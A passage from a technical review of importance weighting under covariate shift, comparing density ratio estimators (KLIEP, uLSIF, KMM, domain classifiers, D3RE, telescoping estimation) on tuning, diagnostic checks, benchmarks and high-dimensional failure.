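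They test two families of functions. The first contains linear functions βᵀx, with β drawn from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over many draws, the score is the squared distance between the weighted training mean and the deployment mean, so users can calculate it without drawing any functions. The second contains indicators that equal 1 on one side of a random plane through the origin and 0 on the other, which are sensitive to more than the mean.

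The choice of test functions for tuning affects the result. Que and Belkin tested one version of their FIRE estimator on images of handwritten digits. Its error on other linear functions was 3.6 after tuning with 50 linear functions and 5.5 after tuning with 50 half-space indicators. Its error on half-space indicators was 1.0 after either tuning. A classifier trained on 100 digits weighted by this version had an error of 8.9% after tuning with linear functions and 6.8% after tuning with half-spaces. With another version of FIRE, linear functions gave the lower error, 5.5% compared with 7.3% for half-spaces. Neither family is reliably better, so it makes sense to include functions that resemble the losses or outcomes the user plans to average.

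The score requires weights at held-out inputs, so it cannot tune the original KMM. It works for KMM with a weight function and for the regularised KMM in the FIRE family.

### Six checks on the fitted weights

A good held-out score only shows that the chosen settings were better than the others tried. The following table shows further checks on six sets of weights for the two-group example. The third column shows group B's share of the total training weight, which should be 50%. The fourth shows the best accuracy a classifier can achieve at distinguishing the weighted training sample from the deployment sample when both count equally. The last column shows the estimated error rate, which is the weighted sum of errors divided by the sum of the weights. The true rate is 25%.

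| Weights in A and B | Average weight | Weighted share of B | Best classifier accuracy | Effective sample size | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratios: 0.625 and 2.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 64 | 25% |
| No weighting: 1 and 1 | 1 | 20% | 65% | 100 | 16% |
| uLSIF with λ = 0.1: 0.556 and 1.667 | 0.78 | 43% | 54% | 75 | 22.9% |
| Relative ratio with α = 0.5: 0.769 and 1.429 | 0.90 | 32% | 59% | 92 | 19.5% |
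| Overcorrected: 0.3 and 3.8 | 1 | 76% | 63% | 34 | 32.8% |
| Uneven: 1.25 in half of A, 0 in the other half, 2.5 in B | 1 | 50% | 50% | 53 | 25% |

The first check is whether the weights average about 1. Even the average of the true weights varies around 1, by roughly their standard deviation divided by √n_tr. In the two-group example this is 0.075, so an average of 0.9 would be unremarkable, but uLSIF's 0.78 suggests shrinkage or missing coverage. KLIEP always passes because it forces the fitted weights to average 1, and any other method passes once the user normalises its weights. In these cases, the check is informative only if the user applies the unnormalised function to held-out training inputs. The check also misses any error that leaves the average unchanged, so equal weights and the overcorrected weights both pass.

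Next, users can compare the weighted training mean of each feature with its deployment mean. They should also do this on held-out inputs, since KMM and log-linear KLIEP match certain averages in the data they were fitted to. The weighted mean has a standard error of roughly the feature's standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so with an effective sample size of 25, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

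Weights can be badly wrong even when the weighted means match. In the Gaussian pair described earlier, the false weighting assigns 2.62 to inputs above 0.30 and zero to the rest. It gives the correct mean but a variance of 0.30 instead of 1, so comparing squares as well as means would expose the problem. Comparing products of features and the shares of inputs above various thresholds detects other errors. None of these checks can detect differences in features that nobody measured.

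Training a new classifier can reveal differences that the user did not think to compare. The user trains it to distinguish deployment inputs from weighted training inputs, giving the two sets equal total weight, and then tests it on inputs that were not used to fit either the classifier or the ratio estimator. If the weights are right, its accuracy should be close to 50%. The classifier should be a different type of model from the one that produced the weights, because if a linear domain classifier missed a difference in variance, another linear classifier would probably miss it too.

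Accuracy close to 50% is weak evidence that the weights are correct if the classifier is too simple or the test sample is small. Accuracy can also understate a serious local problem. In the earlier case, 10% of the deployment inputs form a distant cluster. If the weights are correct everywhere else, the best classifier identifies the whole cluster but can't distinguish the remaining deployment inputs from the weighted training inputs, so its accuracy is only 55%. It therefore helps to check the highest predicted probabilities as well.

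The effective sample size measures how much precision weighting loses, whether or not the weights are correct. In the one-dimensional example, even the true weights reduce 200 training inputs to an effective size of about 13, because about five of the inputs carry half the weight. A classifier's weighted error rate of 25% would then have a standard error of roughly √(0.25 × 0.75 / 13), or 12 percentage points. With an effective size of 64, the standard error would be 5 points. These standard errors are approximate because they don't account for error in the weights or for any tendency of large losses to occur where the weights are large.

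A low effective size therefore means that the estimate will be imprecise, but a high one doesn't show that it is accurate. In the table, the unweighted sample has the highest effective size, yet its estimated error rate is the furthest from the true 25%. The effective size can also stay high when the training data doesn't cover part of the deployment population. If no training input resembles a tenth of that population, there may be no large weight to lower the effective size.

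To check stability, users can repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, which change the kernel centres, the folds and a neural network's starting values. The spread of the final weighted estimate matters more than changes in individual weights, because weight can shift between neighbouring inputs without affecting any average of interest. If the chosen kernel width is at the end of the grid in every run, the grid is probably too narrow.

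Refitting on bootstrap samples drawn from both sets of inputs shows sampling error, which changing the seed does not. In the two-group example, KLIEP has no random steps, so it gives the same answer with every seed, although its weight in group B has a standard error of 0.56 with 100 inputs in each sample. Neither test detects a consistent bias, such as uLSIF's shrinkage of the weight in group B.

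### Rehearsing with a known ratio

The most demanding check creates an artificial shift within the labelled training data. The user selects some examples with known probabilities to form a pretend deployment sample, then draws a pretend training sample from the rest of the pool without selection. The true ratio is then proportional to the selection probability. Because the labels are known in both samples, the user can also test whether the weighted error estimate matches the actual error.

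Sugiyama and colleagues use a rule of this kind in their benchmarks. They scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, pick one feature at random, and accept an example into the deployment sample with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is the value of that feature. An example with x = 0.1 has a 4% chance of acceptance, while one with x above 0.5 is always accepted. They do not return rejected examples to the pool, so the remaining examples still represent the original population.

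This shift is mild. If the chosen feature is uniformly distributed, the true ratio never exceeds 1.5 and the effective sample size is 74% of the actual one. An estimator that passes this test could still fail when the real shift requires weights of 20. Que and Belkin select examples with a probability that rises along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. A parameter controls how steeply the probability rises, so users can make the shift more severe.

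One can also match the simulated shift to the problem at hand by making the selection probabilities proportional to the weights already estimated. The second round of estimation should then recover roughly the same weights. If it makes the large weights much smaller, the first round probably underestimated the large true weights too. This only tests whether the procedure can recover a ratio like the one it found. Any part of the shift that the first estimate missed will also be missing from the simulation.

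An artificial shift cannot create kinds of input that the training data lack, so the training data always cover it better than they cover a deployment population with a new cluster. An artificial shift also leaves p(y|x) unchanged by design, so testing on one cannot show whether p(y|x) stays the same in deployment.

### What current software tunes

The R package densityratio tunes all its main methods automatically. Volker (2026), in *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation*, documents the following defaults for version 0.2.3, released in July 2026:

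| Function | Settings searched | Range of kernel widths, as percentiles of the distances between points |
|---|---|---|
| kliep() | 10 kernel widths, five-fold cross-validation | 25th to 75th |
| ulsif() | 10 kernel widths and 20 values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 | 5th to 95th |
| kmm() | 10 kernel widths, five-fold cross-validation | 25th to 75th |

All three functions use up to 200 kernel centres, twice as many as Kanamori and colleagues used. The range of widths can be too narrow when there are many features. With 20 independent standard normal inputs, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances are 5.6 and 6.9, so all ten widths are nearly the same. Users can supply their own widths instead.

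Unlike the original method, kmm() builds the weights from kernels, so it can predict them at new inputs and use cross-validation. It also imposes no constraints by default and has no argument for B or ε, so users should look for negative weights and check the average. They also need to pass the deployment inputs as the "numerator" sample and the training inputs as the "denominator". Reversing them gives 1/w(x), which in the two-group example is 1.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

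Volker also provides histograms of the estimated ratios and an optional permutation test. The histograms use a log scale by default and show every value below 0.01 as 0.01, which hides negative weights. The permutation test checks whether the two samples come from the same distribution. A significant result is evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show that the weights correct it. The package has no domain classifier and no separate function for the effective sample size, although the latter takes one line of code. To use a domain classifier, users must tune an ordinary classification model and convert its odds to weights.

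## Controlled comparisons of the methods

Sugiyama and colleagues compared their method, KLIEP, with its alternatives in 2008, and Kanamori and colleagues did the same for their method, uLSIF, in 2009. Both groups used the same simulation and nine data sets but set up some of the competing methods differently, so comparing the two papers shows how much a ranking depends on how the methods are set up.

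### One shifted coordinate in up to 20 dimensions

The simulation extends the Gaussian pair to d dimensions and shifts only the first coordinate. It uses 100 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, varies d from 1 to 20, and repeats each setting 100 times. A second version fixes d at 10 and varies the number of training inputs from 50 to 150.

In both papers, the error is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true weights over the training inputs, after each set of weights is divided by its sum. This error does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. If a penalty shrinks every weight by 20%, the error stays the same, but an unnormalised estimate of the deployment loss would be 20% too low.

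In the 2008 results, KLIEP, KMM and logistic regression with suitable kernel widths tended to have smaller errors than density estimation, whose error rises sharply with dimension. When cross-validation chose the widths, KLIEP was significantly more accurate than both logistic regression and density estimation.

Two of these results changed in a 2009 comparison by Kanamori and colleagues. They added a penalty to logistic regression, which had none in the earlier paper, and chose its strength by cross-validation. Logistic regression became the most accurate of the existing methods, about as accurate as uLSIF. KMM performed poorly with its kernel width set to the median distance between inputs, whereas Sugiyama and colleagues had tried several widths. Neither change was due to the methods' objectives.

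Both papers plot the errors without tabulating them, and neither plots the error of equal weights. With 100 training inputs, equal weights would have an error of roughly (e − 1)/100², or 0.00017, in any number of dimensions. A method with a larger error is worse than no weighting, at least by this measure.

Equal weights are also a useful baseline for the second version of the simulation, where every method's error tended to fall as the training sample grew. Weights that sum to 1 get smaller as the sample grows, and so do the differences between them. From 50 to 150 training inputs, the error of equal weights falls about ninefold, even though they don't use the data. An estimator's error therefore has to fall by more than that to show that the estimator benefits from additional training inputs.

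The simulation also leaves out an obvious competitor, logistic regression on the raw inputs. The logarithm of the true ratio is x_1 − 1/2, so this model would have been correct with only d + 1 coefficients. Both papers used logistic regression with Gaussian kernels instead.

### Nine benchmark data sets

The second experiment measures how well a predictor performs after training with the estimated weights. Five of the nine data sets are for regression and four are for classification, with 7 to 21 input variables. Each data set has 100 trials, and each trial uses 100 labelled training examples and 500 deployment inputs. The shift is the mild artificial one from the discussion of tuning, which favours examples with a large value of one randomly chosen feature.

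The predictor is a weighted sum of 50 Gaussian kernels. Sugiyama and colleagues kept this number small because they wanted a misspecified model, for which weighting can help. They use the estimated weights both to fit the predictor and to choose its kernel width and penalty by weighted cross-validation.

The table shows the mean test error divided by the error without weighting, so values below 1 are improvements. The four regression data sets whose names begin with "kin-8" are variants of one task, so the table also gives separate averages for these four and for the other five.

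| Method | Paper | Four kin-8 data sets | Other five | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 2008 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KMM, kernel width 0.01 | 2008 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| KMM, kernel width 0.3 | 2008 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| KMM, kernel width 1 | 2008 | 1.48 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 2008 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Two density estimates | Both | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
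| KLIEP | 2009 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| uLSIF | 2009 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 2009 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| KMM, median distance | 2009 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

KLIEP is the only method in the 2008 paper that improved on equal weights for all nine data sets, with relative errors from 0.86 to 0.99. The standard deviation between trials is close to 0.4 for most methods, so the standard error is about 0.04 for a typical mean on one data set and a little over 0.01 for an average over all nine. KLIEP's average gain of 5% is therefore unlikely to come from the random splits alone, but it is small compared with how much the error varies from one sample of 100 examples to the next.

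The overall ranking depends heavily on the kin-8 data sets. On the other five, every direct method reduced the average error, and KMM with a width of 0.3 had the lowest average, 0.92. Logistic regression reduced the error on each of these five and did about as well as KLIEP. Its average over all nine data sets was 1.07 because of the kin-8 problems, two of which had errors more than 30% higher than without weighting.

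The results for KMM reflect its kernel width more than mean matching itself. The features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so at a width of 0.01 the kernel value between almost any two different inputs is close to zero. The quadratic programme then has no information about where the deployment inputs are and gives nearly the same weight to every example, so an error of 1.00 is expected.

Sugiyama and colleagues tried ten widths and reported these three as representative. If we take the best of the three for each data set, KMM's average error is 0.95, the same as KLIEP's. This is not a fair score for KMM, since finding those widths requires the deployment labels, but it suggests that KLIEP's advantage here came mainly from having a usable tuning procedure. Error can be higher without one, as with Kanamori and colleagues' median-distance rule, which gave an average of 1.17.

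### Computing time in 2009

On the nine data sets, Kanamori and colleagues found that KLIEP took 2.23 times as long as uLSIF, logistic regression 3.27 times as long and KMM 3.50 times as long. Density estimation was slightly faster, taking 0.82 times as long. In the simulation, a full search over nine kernel widths and nine penalties took about five times as long for logistic regression as for uLSIF, which computes its leave-one-out scores from a formula.

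These running-time ratios depend on the software as well as the method. In the same paper, Kanamori and colleagues also used the estimated density ratios to detect outliers in 12 data sets, with R instead of MATLAB and a different solver for KMM's quadratic programme. KMM took 751 times as long as uLSIF, and KLIEP took 11.7 times as long. The closed-form solution is a lasting advantage of uLSIF, but users cannot infer from the 2009 timings how large that advantage is with current software.

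The outlier experiment is a second test of accuracy. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen outlier as more unusual than a randomly chosen regular example, so random guessing scores 0.5. KLIEP averaged 0.685, uLSIF 0.661, KMM 0.608 and logistic regression 0.530. Logistic regression, which had estimated the simulated ratio so accurately, was again less reliable on other data. On one data set it scored as low as 0.161, which means that it usually ranked the outliers as more regular than the regular examples.

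### Neural networks in 10 to 100 dimensions

Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, extends the same simulation to 100 dimensions and adds two neural networks. One is D3RE, a 2021 method by Kato and Teshima that modifies losses such as uLSIF's so that a network cannot reduce them without limit by predicting enormous ratios at individual deployment inputs. The other is Kitazawa's own method, α-Div. With the setting used here, its loss is

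2 E_te[ŵ(x)^(−1/2)] + 2 E_tr[ŵ(x)^(1/2)],

which is always positive. This is twice the exponential loss of AdaBoost, written in terms of the ratio, so α-Div here amounts to a domain classifier with that loss.

The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios over 100 data sets for each dimension. The last row is a calculation, explained below.

| Method | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 30 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
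|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 2.14 | 2.07 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| uLSIF | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| D3RE | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| α-Div | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Weight of 1 everywhere | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

Whether the kernel methods learned anything depends on which distribution the error is averaged over. A constant weight of 1 has an error of E_tr[(w(x) − 1)²] = e − 1, or about 1.72, over the training distribution, and about 15.6 over the deployment distribution, where the largest ratios are much more common. Kitazawa does not specify which distribution the average uses, but the reported errors for KLIEP and uLSIF are close to 1.72 in high dimensions, which suggests that it is the training distribution.

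If the inference is right, KLIEP is worse than no weighting in every dimension tested, while uLSIF is better than no weighting by about 14% in 10 dimensions and 7% in 20. From 30 dimensions onwards, uLSIF's mean score is within about one standard error of the score for a constant weight of 1. KLIEP's error falls as the dimension rises, but this probably isn't an improvement. An estimate that becomes flatter in high dimensions approaches a weight of 1 everywhere, and its error approaches 1.72.

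KLIEP's figures also exclude six runs with errors above 1,000. Even one such run among 100 would have raised the mean for its dimension by about 10, so KLIEP was less stable than the table suggests.

Both networks have lower error than the constant, again assuming the average is over training inputs. α-Div's error is 90% lower than the constant's in 10 dimensions but only 35% lower in 100. The ratio depends only on the first coordinate in every case, so the added difficulty comes entirely from coordinates that do not affect it.

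α-Div has some advantages in this test that other problems may not offer. It models the logarithm of the ratio, and here the true logarithm is linear, whereas a sum of Gaussian kernels cannot follow a ratio that keeps growing. Part of the gap between α-Div and the kernel methods may therefore come from the model instead of the loss. Kitazawa also set the length of α-Div's training separately for different dimensions, from 40 to 60 passes over the data, but trained D3RE for 250 passes in all of them. The description doesn't give the sample sizes, so the dimension at which uLSIF stops helping cannot serve as a general threshold.

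Another of Kitazawa's experiments compares α-Div with a KL-based loss using the same type of model. It uses samples of 10,000 from three-dimensional normal distributions with KL divergences from 1.8 to 31.8, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian pair. The errors of both losses rose steeply with the divergence, and α-Div had no clear advantage. Kitazawa concludes that accuracy depends mainly on how far apart the distributions are.

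The error measure probably exaggerates this effect. In seven of the eight settings, the average of w(x)² over the training distribution is infinite. Any estimate with an upper limit therefore has infinite expected squared error, and the error measured in a finite sample depends on the largest true ratio in that sample. The experiment is good evidence that changing the loss does not solve the problem of large shifts, but weaker evidence of how quickly useful accuracy disappears.

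### A constrained network tested on natural shifts

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) combines several of the earlier ideas in one neural network. The network is trained to minimise uLSIF's least-squares objective, but the importance weights it outputs must average 1, and the weighted training averages of chosen functions, such as x and x², must match their deployment averages. A penalty on the average squared weight limits the loss of effective sample size.

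The first test uses one input variable and 10,000 inputs from each population. Training inputs come from N(0,1) and deployment inputs from N(μ,1), so the effective sample size is exp(−μ²) times the actual one. It is 78% of the actual size when μ is 0.5, 10.5% when μ is 1.5, and 1.8% when μ is 2. These settings cover a much wider range of difficulty than the older simulation, where the figure is always 37%, but they don't test what happens as dimension grows.

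For the two larger shifts, Enabe and Provasi also consider clipping the weights, at 20 for μ = 1.5 and at 60 for μ = 2. For μ = 2, the true weight exceeds 60 in a region that contains about 15% of the deployment population, so the clipped weights there are too small even if the network satisfies the constraint on the average weight.

The second test uses two tabular data sets in which the shift occurred naturally. Enabe and Provasi report that their network reduced classification error in deployment compared with both an unweighted model and classical direct estimators. They committed to their thresholds and random seeds before the evaluation, which made it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. However, they were testing their own method, and on only two data sets.

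One of Enabe and Provasi's preregistered claims failed. A bound on the deployment loss held less often than it should have, and the failures increased with the size of the shift in the labels. They attribute this to the assumption that only the input distribution changes. The older benchmarks could not have exposed this problem because their shifts were artificial. On natural data, a high prediction error may come from a change in p(y|x) even if the estimated ratio is accurate.

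### From ratio error to prediction error

For a fixed model with loss ℓ, Enabe and Provasi give the exact bias caused by an estimated ratio:

E_te[ℓ] − E_tr[ŵ(x) ℓ] = E_tr[(w(x) − ŵ(x)) ℓ].

The bias is the average product of the ratio error and the loss. It is at most the root mean squared error of the ratio times the root mean squared loss. If the loss is bounded, the average absolute error of the ratio also limits the bias, as in Feng and Tian's bound. A sufficiently accurate ratio therefore gives a small bias, but the more accurate of two ratios can still give the larger bias, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

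In the two-group example, the uLSIF weights with λ = 0.1 have a root mean squared error of 0.38. The uneven weights, which double the true weight in half of group A and drop the other half, have a larger error of 0.56. Yet the uneven weights give the classifier's true error rate of exactly 25%, while the uLSIF weights give 17.8%. The errors of the uneven weights cancel within group A because the loss is the same on average in both halves. The largest error in the uLSIF weights is in group B, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes, and no other error offsets it.

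More accurate weights do not always produce a better predictor. Correct weights remove the bias from the training loss, but they also make the fit depend on fewer examples, which adds variance. With 100 training examples, the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias, so weights that are too equal sometimes work better than correct ones. If the predictor's model is nearly right, there is little bias to remove, and weighting mostly adds variance.

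Published results show that the order of the methods by ratio error does not carry over to prediction. Logistic regression was among the most accurate methods on the simulated ratio in 2009, but its weights raised the average prediction error on the nine data sets by 7%. The exponential loss had the smallest ratio errors in Kitazawa's simulation, where it was used to train a neural network. In Menon and Ong's experiment on product reviews, however, weights from the same loss with a linear model gave worse rankings than no weighting. Kitazawa also tried α-Div on product reviews and found that weighting could reduce accuracy as the number of features grew. These tests cannot isolate the effect of ratio error because their data and models differ.

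Training the same predictor with the true weights would help to separate the two effects. In the nine-data-set benchmark, the true weights are known up to a constant because they are proportional to the probability of selecting an example for deployment. Neither Sugiyama and colleagues nor Kanamori and colleagues report results with the true weights, so it is unclear whether KLIEP's 5% improvement is most of what weighting could have achieved on these data or only a small part of it.

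## Why high-dimensional inputs defeat the standard estimators

As inputs gain features, the true density ratio can become so uneven that weighting leaves almost no usable data, and estimates of the ratio can also become inaccurate. Better estimators and more unlabelled data reduce only the estimation error. Enabe and Provasi similarly split the error of a weighted loss into a bias from using the wrong ratio and a random fluctuation that grows with the variability of the weights. In the simulations with one shifted coordinate, the true ratio stayed the same regardless of the number of features, so they measured estimation error alone.

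### Small shifts in many features

Suppose the training inputs have d independent features, each distributed as N(0,1), and deployment raises the mean of every feature by 0.1. Nobody would notice this shift in a single feature, where the best classifier is right only 52% of the time. But the logarithm of the ratio adds up all the features:

log w(x) = 0.1 Σ_k x_k − 0.005d.

The KL divergence from the deployment distribution to the training distribution is 0.005d. The effective sample size is exp(−0.01d) times the actual sample size, and the best classifier has accuracy Φ(0.05√d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

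The last two columns of the table show the estimation error when both populations are known to be normal with variance 1 and only their means have to be estimated. Normalisation removes any constant error in log ŵ(x). With n inputs in each sample, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about √(2d/n) across training inputs. The table shows this as the factor by which a typical weight is wrong.

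| Features | KL divergence | Best accuracy | Effective share of the sample | Typical error factor, n = 1,000 | Typical error factor, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 56% | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 768 | 3.84 | 92% | 0.0005 | 3.5 | 1.13 |

With 100 features, this case is equivalent to the Gaussian pair, because the ratio depends only on the sum of the features, and that sum shifts by exactly one standard deviation. With 768 features, a common length for text embeddings, the shift is 2.8 standard deviations. Reaching an effective sample size of 100 then requires about 216,000 training inputs, even with the true weights.

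The effective sample size that a user calculates will usually look better than the formula's value. For 10,000 training inputs and 768 features, the formula gives about 5, but the true weights in an actual sample typically give several dozen, because the largest weights belong to inputs so rare that the sample doesn't contain them. About 14% of the deployment population lies further out than the most extreme training input is likely to be.

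Larger samples reduce estimation error, but they don't restore the effective sample size lost to the shift. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, a typical weight is wrong by only 13%, but the effective share of the sample is still 0.0005. With 1,000 inputs in each, the weights are poor even if there is no shift. Two samples of that size from the same population would produce weights that cut the effective size of a held-out training sample to about 21% of its actual size.

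These figures assume the features are independent. If every pair of the 768 features had a correlation of 0.1, the same shift would leave an effective share of 0.91, because the features would be mostly redundant. If half the means rose by 0.1 and the other half fell by 0.1, the same correlation would reduce the share to 0.0002, slightly lower than under independence. The number of features alone therefore doesn't determine how extreme the ratio is.

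### One kernel width for every distance

KMM, KLIEP and uLSIF usually rely on a Gaussian kernel with a single width, which is informative only if some pairs of inputs are much closer together than others. With many independent features, nearly all pairs are about the same distance apart. The distance between two standard normal inputs with d features averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is. With 768 features, nearly all distances lie between 37 and 41. In the example above, a training input is on average only 0.1 further from a deployment input than from another training input.

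With a kernel width of 2, the kernel value between two inputs is typically about 10⁻⁸³, so every input is effectively isolated from the others. KLIEP and uLSIF then handle every deployment input as they handled the distant cluster described earlier. With 100 kernels, KLIEP gives appreciable weight to no more than about 100 training inputs, and uLSIF's penalty makes the weights practically zero.

Choosing the kernel width by held-out score rules out such narrow kernels, but wide kernels make the weights nearly constant. If the width equals the median distance, nearly all kernel values lie between 0.58 and 0.64. KLIEP and uLSIF do not allow negative coefficients, so each weight is a sum of these nearly equal values, multiplied by nonnegative coefficients that are the same for every input. After normalisation, nearly all the weights must lie between 0.95 and 1.05, whereas 95% of the true weights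 in the example lie between 0.0001 and 5.5. This explains why the kernel methods' errors approached that of a constant weight of 1 in the 10-to-100-dimension benchmark.

An intermediate width doesn't solve the problem. If we average the kernel between x and the inputs of each population, the deployment average divided by the training average is

w(x)^(1/(1 + σ²)).

With σ = 10, a true weight of 100 changes this quotient by only 5%. Individual kernel values vary much more, but almost all of that variation comes from chance differences in the features. With σ = 1, the quotient would preserve more of the signal, but the averages would depend on inputs closer together than any in a realistic sample.

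The loss of information weakens KMM's objective. With the kernel width set to the median distance, the RKHS means of the two populations are 0.42 apart for the one-dimensional Gaussian pair but only 0.055 apart with 768 features, although the shift is 2.8 times as large. Sampling error alone would separate the means of two samples of 1,000 by about 0.03. Equal weights therefore nearly match the means, and the correct weights can improve the objective only slightly.

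The Gaussian kernel remains universal in theory, but at this width it responds mainly to the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. The terms that would detect a change in the correlations between features are about a hundred times smaller than the inner-product term. Real features are usually correlated, so distances between inputs vary more than in this example, and lowering the dimension before estimating can make kernels usable again.

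### Classifiers where the samples do not meet

A domain classifier with linear features needs no kernel width, but in high dimensions it often separates the samples by chance. With 768 continuous features, a linear classifier can almost always separate two samples of 700 each perfectly, even if they come from the same population. Log loss is then almost the same whether the predicted odds are large or enormous.

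Where neither sample has points, the data do not constrain the log odds, so the estimate depends on how the model extrapolates. Xu and colleagues note that networks built from rectified linear units, a common type, extrapolate linearly. They trained a small network on 1,000 draws from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions. The estimated ratio could be far below the true ratio where the density in the denominator was close to zero.

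Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this failure the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats (the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms), but above that their estimates were often severely wrong.

"Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation" isolates the cause with a one-dimensional problem that removes most other sources of error. Two normal distributions were centred at zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which was fitted by grid search. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the truth. The ratio of the narrow density to the broad one exceeds 1 only within about five millionths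 of zero, and there is only a 4% chance that any of the 10,000 broad samples falls there. The KL divergence in this problem is about 13 nats, so a divergence below 20 nats does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Rhodes and colleagues found that exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. Kitazawa cites a related lower bound for estimating the KL divergence. In large samples, the variance of an estimate from N samples is at least (exp(KL) − 1)/N. If the KL divergence is 20 nats, getting the standard error down to 1 nat takes at least about 485 million samples.

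### Networks that lower the loss without learning the ratio

Flexible networks can fail even when the true ratio is moderate. The sample version of the least-squares objective is

J = (1/(2n_tr)) Σ_i ŵ(x_i)² − (1/n_te) Σ_j ŵ(x′_j).

A network that outputs 0 at every training input and M at every deployment input has loss J = −M, which decreases without limit as M grows. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) calls this train-loss hacking. The version of KLIEP's loss that subtracts the average training weight has the same weakness. Log loss cannot fall below zero, but a network can still approach zero by making the ratio larger and larger at deployment inputs. Capping the network's output doesn't help, because the network can still output the cap at every deployment input and 0 at every training input.

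Their correction, D3RE, assumes that the true ratio has an upper limit and uses a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that limit. Then p_tr(x) − C p_te(x) is never negative, so with unlimited data

½ E_tr[ŵ(x)²] − (C/2) E_te[ŵ(x)²] ≥ 0

for any function ŵ. In a finite sample, an overfitted network can make this quantity negative. D3RE splits J into this quantity and a remainder,

J = {½ E_tr[ŵ²] − (C/2) E_te[ŵ²]} + E_te[(C/2) ŵ² − ŵ],

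and replaces the part in braces with zero whenever its sample estimate is negative. The remainder is smallest when ŵ = 1/C, so raising the ratio beyond 1/C at deployment inputs no longer lowers the loss. Kato and Teshima also recommend a variant that, whenever the part in braces becomes negative, temporarily takes gradient steps that increase it.

The correction gives the loss a lower limit of −1/(2C), but a network can still reach that limit with a bad solution, by outputting 1/C at every deployment input and 0 at every training input. The choice of C, the size of the network and the length of training therefore all matter.

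Kato and Teshima tested the method on the simulation with one shifted coordinate, using 1,000 inputs from each population and 50 trials. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated ratio. The last row shows the error of equal weights, assuming Kato and Teshima averaged the error over training inputs.

| Method | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 30 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uLSIF with Gaussian kernels | 2.38 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
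| Network with the least-squares loss | 1.27 | 2.69 | 3.72 | 8.72 | 4.85 |
| D3RE, 1/C = 2 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| D3RE, 1/C = 20 | 1.17 | 3.10 | 5.43 | 8.80 | 11.56 |
| Weight of 1 everywhere | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

Kato and Teshima label these settings as values of C, but the results make sense only if the settings are values of 1/C. For instance, a setting of 0.8 gave errors between 1.70 and 1.82, close to the 1.76 that a constant weight of 0.8 would give.

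The uncorrected network was worse than equal weights from 20 dimensions onwards. D3RE prevented this, but only with a low limit, and in 100 dimensions its best error was only 5% below that of equal weights. That limit discourages ratios above 2 at deployment inputs, although the true ratio is above 2 for 42% of the deployment population. In high dimensions, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the estimate close to 1. Users also cannot choose the limit by comparing errors against the true ratio, as was done for the table, because they do not know the true ratio.

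D3RE did better on images. Kato and Teshima used the estimated ratio to distinguish one class of CIFAR-10 photographs from the other nine. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member. On the five classes reported, a small network with the uncorrected least-squares loss scored between 0.75 and 0.77, and the corrected version scored between 0.82 and 0.96. On handwritten digits, both scored above 0.99. These scores depend only on how the ratio ranks the images, so they don't show that its values would be accurate as weights.

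### Telescoping: many small ratios instead of one large one

If classification fails because the samples are too easy to separate, one remedy is to create harder classification problems between them. Rhodes and colleagues insert intermediate distributions p_1, ..., p_(m−1) between the two populations and write the ratio as a product:

w(x) = [p_te(x)/p_1(x)] × [p_1(x)/p_2(x)] × ... × [p_(m−1)(x)/p_tr(x)].

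Each intermediate density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. The method, telescoping density-ratio estimation, has three steps:

1. **Create intermediate samples.** Pair deployment inputs with training inputs at random and mix each pair as √(1 − α²) x′ + α x. Raising α from 0 to 1 in stages turns the deployment sample into the training sample. For discrete data, replace one block of features at a time instead.
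2. **Train a classifier for each neighbouring pair of samples.** The classifiers are usually one neural network with shared layers and a separate output for each pair. The training loss is the average of their log losses.
3. **Add the log odds.** Evaluate every classifier at the same input x. With equal sample sizes, the sum of their log odds estimates log w(x).

In the example with 768 features, mixing with α = 0.66, 0.87 and 0.97 divides the shift into four nearly equal parts. The best classifier for the whole shift is right 92% of the time, but the best one for each part is right only about 64% of the time. Each part's classifier therefore has plenty of data where its two samples overlap. The user has to choose the number of intermediate samples and their spacing.

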